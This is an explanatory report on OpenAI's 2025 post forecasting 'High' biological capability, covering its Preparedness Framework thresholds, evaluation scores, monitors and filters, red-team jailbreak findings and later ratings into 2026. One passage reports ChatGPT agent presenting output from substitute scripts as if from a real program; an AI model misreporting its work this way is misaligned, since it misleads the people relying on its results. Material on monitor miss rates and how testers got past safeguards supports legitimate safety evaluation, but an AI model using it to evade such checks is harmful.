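# OpenAI's June 2025 post "Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology"

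## How OpenAI rated biological risk before June 2025

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, tests its major AI models before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, including abilities in biology. Much biological knowledge is dual-use. For example, advice that helps a vaccine researcher fix a failed experiment could also help someone fix a failed attempt to grow a pathogen. In its post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI forecast that its upcoming models would reach "High" biological capability.

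"High" is a term from the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to measure dangerous capabilities and decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI wrote the policy, applies it and can amend it. By June 2025, OpenAI had released two versions of the policy and had warned twice, in the system cards it publishes with its models, that its models were close to High.

### The beta of December 2023

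The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from 18 December 2023. ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, had already helped OpenAI's competitor Anthropic write a similar policy and published an outline of the approach that September. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists judged OpenAI's framework structurally similar to that outline.

The beta had four levels of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. A High model enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to make a threat. A Critical model enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enabled anyone to make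 a known one, or could carry out the whole process of making a threat without a human when connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI graded each model's risk twice, once without its safety measures and once with them. It could release a model only if the second grade was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that grade was High or lower.

The second grade was a poor guide because a model with refusal training will score near zero when testers ask dangerous questions plainly, and that score doesn't measure how well the model will resist a user who tries to get round the refusals. OpenAI came to the same view, and in version 2 it called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". It had also conceded in the beta that its levels were "speculative". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was very happy that the document existed, but found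 it very vague in places and thought the Critical thresholds were too high.

### Version 2 and its two thresholds

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite this version. In version 2, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in the work. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, which left a category for biology and chemistry alone. Within that category, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both fields because biological threats can be more severe.

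The whole policy concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, summarizes the two remaining levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to such harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The full definitions for biology and chemistry are as follows.

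| Threshold | What the model can do | The harm OpenAI ties to it | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, over and above unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Terror attacks by non-state actors with known kinds of biological or chemical threat become significantly more likely and more frequent | Keep security controls of the High standard during development, and have misuse safeguards of the High standard in place before external release |
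| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control (high mortality, easy transmission); or, with tools and equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | A novel threat of that severity could cause millions of deaths and significantly disrupt public life, with few safeguards available to society | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard; contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness |

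The 2021 baseline matters because it is fixed. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before it, every step could look small, and a long series of small steps would never cross the threshold.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the biology thresholds stronger than before and better defined. The definitions are certainly tidier, but on two points they are looser. The beta rated a model High if it let an expert develop even a weak novel threat, because OpenAI regarded that as an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker or absent. That clause is gone. So is the clause that made a model Critical once it let anyone at all, trained or not, create a known threat. Under version 2 such a model is merely High, and OpenAI may release it behind safeguards where the beta would have put its further development in question.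 OpenAI's own list of changes mentions neither deletion.

At High, OpenAI must show that at least one of several kinds of safeguard covers each plausible known route to severe harm. The model may refuse dangerous requests and withstand attempts to trick it. Automated monitors and human reviewers may catch a malicious user before the harm grows too large. Or OpenAI may limit access to people it has reason to trust. OpenAI gives examples of each kind and of ways to test them, but no figure for how well any of them must work. It requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. thezvi doubted that such safeguards could do more than buy time, since nobody yet knows how to make them robust. OpenAI is supposed to start work on them as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding that it has.

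### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence first. It reads a Capabilities Report of test results and, if a model has reached a threshold, a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject their advice or decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

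So only the board has a binding check on the chief executive. OpenAI also made outside scrutiny more optional in version 2. In the beta, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2, it brings in outside testers if it decides a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

Section 4.3, on "marginal risk", lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is doing so. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve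 little if an equally capable one is available without them. The clause is an odd fit with the 2021 baseline, because a rival's release can change what OpenAI must do about a High model even though it can't change whether the model counts as High.

### The ratings of early 2025

OpenAI gave its first warning under its old rules, in the *Deep Research System Card* of 25 February 2025. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature, powered by an early version of the model o3, that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI rated it Medium for chemical and biological threats. The model could help experts plan the operational side of reproducing a known biological threat. OpenAI added that several of the biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and it expected them to cross that line "in the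 near future". It also urged others to prepare for a world where information is much less of a barrier, for example by strengthening physical security around materials that could contribute to such threats.

In April, OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, the first models released under version 2. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached High in any category. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* repeated the February warning almost word for word. With the Medium level abolished, outsiders had little besides this warning to judge how far below High the models were. thezvi had regretted the loss of the lower levels largely for this reason.

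OpenAI ran the tests on the versions it planned to release and on versions without refusal training, which better indicate what a model can do. Three of the tests had human scores for comparison.

| Test | Human scores | Deep research | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio | Average 40% | 62% at best | Above 40% |
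| 108 written-answer questions on errors planted in common published laboratory protocols | PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | 28% at best | Below 54%; only o3 with web access and no refusal training passed 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely reaches print | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | 72% at best | Above 63%, none above 80% |

Another set of long-form questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. The unrestricted models scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI considered the test close to saturation, the point at which scores no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. The launch versions refused the operational questions.

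The results were mixed. Models did well on multiple-choice questions but much worse when they had to work out unaided what had gone wrong in a procedure, which is closer to the help a struggling novice would need. Experts from the contractor Signature Science also probed deep research for ideas for new biological threats. They saw a clear advance on the earlier model o1, but deep research never reached High or Critical in 31 scenarios and produced nothing they judged both novel and feasible. Another group of experts, after limited use of deep research, concluded that it would not fully enable the average novice. On this evidence, the ratings of Medium in February and "below High" in April look defensible, as does the warning.

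Since o3 was below High, version 2 did not require OpenAI to produce a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still added a monitor that could block answers on biological and chemical risk. Testers spent about a thousand hours eliciting 309 unsafe conversations, and the monitor missed four of them in a simulation. The simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those cases.

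### What the tests leave out

A High rating means that novices could use the model to succeed at something they would otherwise have failed at, but nearly all the tests behind the ratings measure how well models answer questions. They don't test whether a person can do the laboratory work, such as keeping a culture alive or noticing that a sample looks wrong, and someone who has read the right answer may still be unable to carry it out. In the beta framework, OpenAI had sketched experiments somewhat closer to the definition, in which students would write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a model. The two 2025 system cards contain no such comparison, either on paper or in a laboratory. Version 2 of the framework does list laboratory studies among the "deep dives" that can check the automated tests, and in the June post OpenAI planned to run some, with novices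 attempting harmless proxy tasks.

The scores can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats them as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or more time might get better results from the same model.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from April 2025, is a written test of laboratory methods and experimental troubleshooting that excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a later model from another developer, puts experts' accuracy on the text-only questions at 21.1%, so their scores are a weak standard of comparison. A model that outscores them has shown rare knowledge, but not that it could guide a novice from start to finish. The same report describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of end-to-end capability for misuse. Even so, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, the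 research group Epoch AI considered the test substantially more informative about real-world risk than the older public question sets because it directly targets the unwritten know-how involved in work with animal pathogens.

Critics had made the general point well before the June post. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions. Five days before OpenAI's forecast, after Anthropic had applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, Ho and Berg (2025) took up the question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a newsletter for Epoch AI. They argued that public benchmarks saturate quickly and have uncertain implications for biological risk, and that existing evaluations do not fully address the doubts of those most sceptical that language models add to that risk. Such sceptics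 can accept every score in the system cards and still hold that the bottleneck is hands-on laboratory skill.

The definition of High does not specify what share of novices a model must help, and better experiments would not fill that gap. A model that enabled one novice in ten thousand to make a known threat could fit the wording, and so could one that enabled them all. This difference matters in practice because the danger comes from the few who are both malicious and unusually able, and an average can hide them. The experts who examined deep research spoke of "the average novice", which suggests one reading, but OpenAI never adopted it as the rule. Version 2, its announcement and the o3 card contain no figure.

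## What the post of 18 June 2025 said, and the first reactions

OpenAI published its February and April warnings in system cards, which few people outside the field read. In June, it gave the warning its own post, most of which described the safeguards OpenAI was building.

OpenAI began the post by saying that its models were already helping scientists identify the drugs most likely to succeed in human trials, and that models could soon help design vaccines, enzymes for sustainable fuels and treatments for rare diseases. But it said a model that can reason over biological data or guide an experiment could also help someone with minimal expertise recreate a biological threat, or help highly skilled people make a biological weapon. Both would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, which OpenAI considered a barrier, though not an absolute one.

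OpenAI then forecast that "upcoming AI models" would reach High. It gave no model name, date or probability, so readers could not tell from the post alone when the forecast had failed.

Until then, OpenAI had been confident that its models were safe to release because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks. It had explained this two months earlier in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. That argument no longer works for biology once a model reaches High, and safety then depends on the safeguards.

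OpenAI described its approach as prevention and did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It acknowledged that acting early means relying on indirect evidence. Its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would arrive at a biological weapon, and they can't definitively predict real misuse. The tests might flag a model that would not help anyone in practice, or miss one that would.

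OpenAI also said that specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism had helped it work out how an attack might happen, and that people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology had helped create and check its test data. It was working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI models, and had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on AI in laboratory settings. OpenAI did not name any individual experts or report what they had advised.

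### The five measures

OpenAI trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. Dual-use requests, such as those about virology experiments or genetic engineering, are harder to handle. OpenAI wanted the model to give the general public high-level answers to these, without step-by-step instructions or help with failed laboratory work. Honest researchers lose some useful help as a result. The approach also does little about the "highly skilled actors" OpenAI mentioned at the start, because experts can supply the missing steps, though novices usually can't.

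Automated monitors check for suspicious biological activity in every product that runs a frontier model. If they flag an answer as unsafe, they block it and start an automated review, with a human reviewer joining when needed. The monitors are separate from the model's refusal training, so they can still block an unsafe answer if a user persuades the model to give one.

OpenAI uses its reasoning models together with human reviewers to find misuse. It can suspend the user's account, investigate the user further and, "in egregious cases", notify the police. Suspension goes further than blocking a single answer, which leaves the user free to rephrase the question, but OpenAI did not discuss what happens if the same person opens another account.

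To test these safeguards, OpenAI hired red teams, people who try to break safeguards on purpose. It had trouble finding people who could both trick a model and judge whether the biology they extracted was dangerous, so it hired experts in each skill and paired them for the most sophisticated tests. The teams attack the whole system, as a determined and well-resourced adversary would.

The last measure protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model on other computers, where OpenAI could not block answers or suspend accounts. The protections OpenAI listed were restricted access, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data, constant monitoring and a programme against insider threats.

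The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the plan, and OpenAI was already using early versions of it on many current models, including o3, which it rated below High. OpenAI was therefore using these safeguards before its own rules required them, and it reported that the practice had improved its technical systems and human review. It gave no figures for any of the five measures, and said it was withholding details that could help people get around the safeguards. That is a good reason not to explain how a filter works, but a weaker one for omitting its success rate, since OpenAI had published such a result for o3 in April.

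### The promises

OpenAI then discussed risks that safeguards on its own models can't address. It said that other developers might take fewer precautions and that tools for making genetic material were becoming easier to get. It worded some of its plans much more firmly than others.

| Subject | What OpenAI wrote | How definite it was |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefense summit | It would bring selected government researchers and non-governmental organisations together in July to discuss dual-use risks and the use of its models in biodefense | It gave a month, and outsiders could check that the event took place |
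| Laboratory studies | It was investing in studies of how well novices succeed at harmless stand-in tasks | No date, size or undertaking to publish |
| Access for vetted institutions | It was developing rules for giving them "maximally helpful" models, for work such as diagnostics and countermeasures | No date and no criteria for the vetting |
| Synthesis screening | Governments and companies should work together on defences, which could include stronger checks on orders for synthetic genetic material and earlier detection of new pathogens | A recommendation, with no task for OpenAI itself |
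| Start-ups | It would be "actively involved" in speeding up new companies that work on AI and biosecurity | No sum of money and no programme |

Because OpenAI planned to give the public cautious answers, a laboratory developing a vaccine would get the same reduced help as an anonymous user unless it had vetted access. Granting that access requires OpenAI to decide which institutions to trust.

### What the footnote left out

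In a footnote to the post, OpenAI explained the High level of its Preparedness Framework. It described a High model as one that could give novices with some relevant training "meaningful assistance" in making a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI left out three limits that are in the framework: the comparison with the tools of 2021, the word "known" to describe the threats, and the word "counterfactual", which means that the help must make a difference.

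High sounds easier to reach without the comparison, since even a textbook can give a novice meaningful assistance. A reader of the footnote might reasonably wonder why OpenAI's existing models didn't already qualify. Omitting the word "known" also makes High sound more frightening, because the footnote could then cover weapons that nobody has made before. In the framework, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat belongs to Critical, the level above.

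The omission looks like simplification, since OpenAI linked to the framework and the full definition stayed in force. But two of the news reports discussed below quoted the footnote's shorter version to explain the threshold, so their readers learned of High without the limits that define it. The safety newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had found even the full definition unclear about what exactly the biological capability at High was.

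### Heidecke's interview

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach the High level. Outsiders could check that prediction, although OpenAI gave no exact timeframe and the word "imminent" came from the headline.

He also said that AI could not yet create completely unknown biological threats, a limit missing from the footnote. OpenAI was more worried, he said, about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

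Heidecke told Axios that OpenAI needed "near perfection" in systems that detect and prevent harmful use, and that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. People would have to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed and act before any harm followed.

OpenAI's own published result shows how demanding this is. In a simulation, the monitor on o3 had missed four of 309 unsafe conversations. It caught about 98.7%, slightly less than the 99% that Heidecke considered insufficient. The comparison is a little harsh, since testers had worked hard to produce those conversations and the monitor was only one of several layers. But adding a layer may not be enough either. If a filter misses one dangerous conversation in a hundred and human reviewers miss one in a hundred of those, one in ten thousand still gets through, ten times the rate that Heidecke called too high.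 The actual rate could be higher, because a disguise that fools the filter may also fool the reviewers.

His description also differs from the post, in which human reviewers get involved mainly after an automated system has flagged something. It is therefore unclear who would notice a conversation that no system flagged. OpenAI's framework contains no standard as strict as "near perfection".

### How the press reported it

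Most outlets treated the post as a warning and relied heavily on the interview. In Fortune, Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*, reported Heidecke's main points, including his remark about known threats. The summary above the article was less careful, describing High as OpenAI's highest risk tier, although Critical is higher, and extending the danger to people with no scientific background, although novices in the framework have a basic technical background.

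In the original interview, Heidecke's comment about near perfection was about catching misuse, but its meaning changed as it spread. Nolan connected it with "highly accurate testing systems", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025) and Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025) both applied it to testing models before release. The difference matters because a flawless test would only show that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI would still have to stop people from misusing it.

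All three outlets also wrote of a "high-risk classification", but High is a level of capability rather than risk. OpenAI argues that it can release such a model because good safeguards can keep the risk low while the capability stays high.

Futurism was much more hostile. It accused OpenAI of "bragging" that its coming models might be able to build "brand-new bioweapons", although Heidecke had said nearly the opposite in a quote the article includes. Futurism's other complaint is more convincing. It objected that OpenAI was continuing to build models with dangerous abilities when it could have tried to avoid those abilities altogether. OpenAI had argued in the post that the same abilities drive medical progress, but it had not discussed whether a model could be useful to medicine without the most dangerous knowledge. Futurism also imagined a US government agency using the technology for harm.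 The scenario is far-fetched as told, but vetted access would place trust in governments.

The consumer technology site BGR assured readers that the news was "not as bad as it sounds", but its article, *Here's why ChatGPT needs to know how to make bioweapons* (2025), opens with talk of "novel biothreats". The article also reported that a human reviewer may read conversations the system flags, a consequence of the safeguards that matters to ordinary users. Like BGR, Jackson (2025) quoted the footnote's definition in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*. She set the post among other warnings of that year and noted that it came one day after OpenAI accepted a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense.

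### Anthropic's step in May

Several of these reports compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) that on 22 May Anthropic announced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4. The level is part of Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

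SiliconANGLE took the label to mean that Claude Opus 4 was powerful enough to be used in creating bioweapons. Anthropic had claimed less, explaining in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests put the model below the threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had prepared the measures in anticipation of stronger models, even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

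The two companies' measures are similar, but Anthropic explained more about the purpose of its own. It uses separate AI models, trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, to check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of content in real time. Its main concern is a "universal jailbreak", a single method that repeatedly gets past the safeguards and yields a long series of helpful answers. Anthropic does not try to withhold every isolated fact, and it admitted that the filters may sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI did not similarly distinguish the failures it could tolerate from those it couldn't.

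Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them under this limit would take a thief a long time, giving Anthropic a better chance of noticing. OpenAI also listed controls on outgoing data to protect its weights, but did not explain how they work.

By mid-June both companies had filters running on a leading model, so their practices were more alike than their labels. Formally, Anthropic had placed a model it couldn't clear under its stricter standard, while OpenAI had cleared o3 and added safeguards anyway. OpenAI's own framework therefore left it free to weaken those safeguards later, and the framework's full obligations would begin with a future model.

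Ho and Berg's analysis helps in judging both decisions. They concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but still found Anthropic's precaution largely justified. They reasoned that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous, so developers lose their grounds for ruling out the danger as models master the tests.

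The same reasoning supports OpenAI's decision to prepare, although OpenAI had published less evidence for it. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini, and noted that OpenAI's biology section was shorter than in earlier system cards. They also considered the objection that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. One reply is that many people already have access to such a laboratory, which gives some support to OpenAI's remark that physical barriers are not absolute.

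Laboratory studies of the kind OpenAI planned would be better evidence, but Ho and Berg did not expect them to settle the question. A study can exaggerate the help a model gives if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can understate the help if it ends too soon or its volunteers are less motivated than a real attacker.

### Was it self-promotion?

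Futurism was wrong about the weapons, but the charge of bragging still deserves an answer, because AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful. Some of the post reads like promotion. OpenAI predicted that safety and security would "pencil out for investors" and said it wanted deeper partnerships with the US government. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, used the occasion to tell Axios that the United States should lead the worldwide build-out of AI. The defence contract makes the post look more promotional, though its timing alone doesn't show why OpenAI published the post.

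However, OpenAI's framework bars it from releasing a model rated High until safeguards are in place. In the footnote, OpenAI accepted that this could mean delaying a release, limiting who can use a model or switching off features, "even if it disappoints users". The cautious answers also make its product less useful to biologists who pay for it. Ho and Berg suspected that AI companies have a reason to understate biological capabilities, because an alarming result brings extra safety work. If so, publicity is a poor explanation for the forecast itself. The forecast also matches what OpenAI had been writing in its system cards since February.

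The stronger criticism is that the post added few firm commitments. The requirement for safeguards before releasing a model rated High came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company had already adopted and could amend. The biodefense summit was the only new promise with a date.

In July, OpenAI applied the plan to a product by treating ChatGPT agent as High capability. Writing for the non-profit NTI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, the biosecurity specialist Teran praised OpenAI's precaution but asked how well the safeguards would resist attack and how the company would vet researchers. The newsletter Transformer was less comfortable, saying that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies", as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

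## How OpenAI has rated its models since July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, 29 days after the post. It can research questions on the web, operate a browser, run code and read files that a user connects to it. This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and chose the rating as a precaution.

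### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

The agent scored barely higher than earlier models on the written tests that OpenAI had used earlier in the year. On virology troubleshooting, it beat the human average of 40%, but so did every other model compared, including the much older GPT-4o, and it did no better than its predecessors. It scored higher than any other model on the protocol questions, but below the median PhD scientist's 42%. On questions about know-how that is rarely published, it passed the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the expert consensus (80%), as earlier models had.

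The evidence from the protocol questions was weaker than in April, when one version of o3 had narrowly beaten the median expert. That version's score also dropped below 42% after OpenAI did more to exclude answers that a model could look up.

SecureBio found a clearer difference. Eight of its staff tried a version of the agent without refusal training and judged it better than o3 at tasks that require finding and combining many sources, and about as good otherwise. On ten very hard biology questions that depend mainly on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which makes any other model look better by comparison. However, the agent did no better than o3 on 15 virology questions picked in a similar way, so the selection alone may not explain the result.

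Two SecureBio virologists also found that the agent could handle several linked parts of a request at once, from background reading to experimental design and practical help. It was less reliable with specialist software. When it failed to install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it had come from the program.

OpenAI asked seven other experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted agent. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the agent still made errors of detail that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts were worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Their findings don't clearly show whether the agent is above or below the threshold.

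### Can small gains add up to High?

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model over it. Such improvements add up because the framework compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline.

AI Lab Watch found that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI rated High, performed much like o3, which OpenAI had rated below High only three months earlier. The agent's better research skills could help an attacker, as SecureBio thought, but they are a weak reason to rate two such similar models differently. The rating is easier to defend if it meant that OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability. In that case, o3 probably deserved the same caution.

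OpenAI also ran an experiment with people who had no background in biology. Participants took two one-hour written quizzes on making known biological agents. They had search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one subject and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other.

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. The participants also used the agent with its safeguards on. The result is mildly reassuring about the safeguards, but it is weak evidence of how much the model could help a novice without them, which is what the High threshold concerns.

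### How well the safeguards held

OpenAI published more about resistance to attack, which Teran had asked about, than it had in June. Its analysis covered both novices and experts creating known biological threats, although the High threshold mentions only novices. It expected an attacker to need the model's help over weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks and catching users who repeatedly asked for such help.

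A fast filter first picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught 96% of biology-related content. The reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous exchanges in a deliberately difficult set, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless. The set included exchanges that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the model is likely to catch a larger share in ordinary use. Still, 84% is well short of the "near perfection" that Heidecke asked for in June.

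Outside testers found weaknesses before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information that an ordinary attacker would not have, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI fixed all seven. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, found three attacks that got through some but not all of the defences. It worried that the system relied too heavily on one kind of monitoring, but considered the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI accepted that people might find new universal attacks after release, and planned to limit the damage with account bans, rewards for researchers who reported attacks, and quick repairs.

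OpenAI was much vaguer about protecting the model's weights from theft. It listed mostly the same measures as in June, but did not say whether they met the High security standard its framework requires, and it published no test results for them. Outsiders could therefore check only part of its claim to have put High safeguards in place.

### From "treat as" to "meet"

In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family as High, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. It also described the model as "near the High threshold", which suggests OpenAI did not think the model had clearly crossed it. OpenAI did not change the wording until autumn 2026.

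| Release | Models | OpenAI's wording on biology |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "Treat" as High, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking | "Treat" as High, without definitive evidence |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | "Treating" as High |
| August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | "Treating" as High |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Reaches" High in the summary, "treating" as High in the biology section |
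| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | "Meet" the High threshold |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's High rating in two different ways. In the summary, OpenAI said it had "determined" that Astra reaches High, which is a claim about what the model can do. In the biology section, it called the rating precautionary and added that further laboratory studies might change it. Treating a model as High in this way commits OpenAI to safeguards without claiming that the model meets the threshold. OpenAI used four tests to reach the rating.

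| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31%, about the 80th-percentile expert | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54%, the 80th-percentile expert | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that rarely reaches print, 60 questions | 80%, the expert consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert | 48.4% | 63.5% |

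OpenAI counted three of the four as passes. It treats refusals as correct answers because a model may know something it declines to explain, so the scores are an upper limit on the model's ability. Astra passes the know-how test only with this adjustment. OpenAI also suspects that the know-how test and the test on unpublished protocols are saturated, and it may retire both. Virology is the only test that Astra passes without counting refusals as correct and that OpenAI does not suspect is saturated.

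These figures are hard to compare with those of 2025, so a reader can't track the models' progress toward the threshold simply by comparing system cards. OpenAI used to give the experts' average in virology as 40%, but now gives 22.1%, on a slightly different set of questions. It now describes 54% on the protocol questions as the 80th-percentile expert's score, but called the same figure the expert consensus when it reported ChatGPT agent's results.

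Astra had mixed results in SecureBio's tests. It scored a record 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on practical questions about human pathogens and did worse on the hardest general biology questions. It improved most on computer-based work. When asked to reconstruct published biological AI models, the version of Astra without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

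GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. thezvi quotes OpenAI's determination that both new models "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. He also reports that their scores on the High tests fell slightly, so better scores can't explain the firmer word "meet". He doesn't mention a new laboratory study with novices, the kind of evidence OpenAI said in September might change its view.

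The change of wording makes little practical difference because OpenAI applies High safeguards in either case, so how well they work matters more. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts with OpenAI's filters off, while the best systems refuse more than 90% with their filters on. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the filters. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that, in early tests, GPT-6.2 was less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to get round the rules. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse.

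### Why GPT-6.2 is not rated Critical in biology

OpenAI looked for Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra using four prediction tests as proxies for some of the skills needed to design a novel threat. Three of the tests were new and used unpublished laboratory measurements, so that a model could not look up the answers.

Astra stayed below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four tests. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 at predicting whether altered virus shells, of a type used in gene therapy, would assemble properly. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on a test of how mutations change a human protein. It also fell well short of the thresholds on virus entry into cells and on the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for the three new tests, and said choosing them was difficult.

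According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 made a little progress overall on the Critical tests. Among outside assessors, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Sequitur's evaluation, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check the results. This work would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments and recovered from mistakes without further guidance.

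Of the tests Turner describes, this one comes closest to testing the part of the Critical definition about working without human intervention. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and a simulated sample can't go wrong in all the ways a real one can. The large gain is therefore a reason to run harder tests, but it isn't enough to rate the model Critical.

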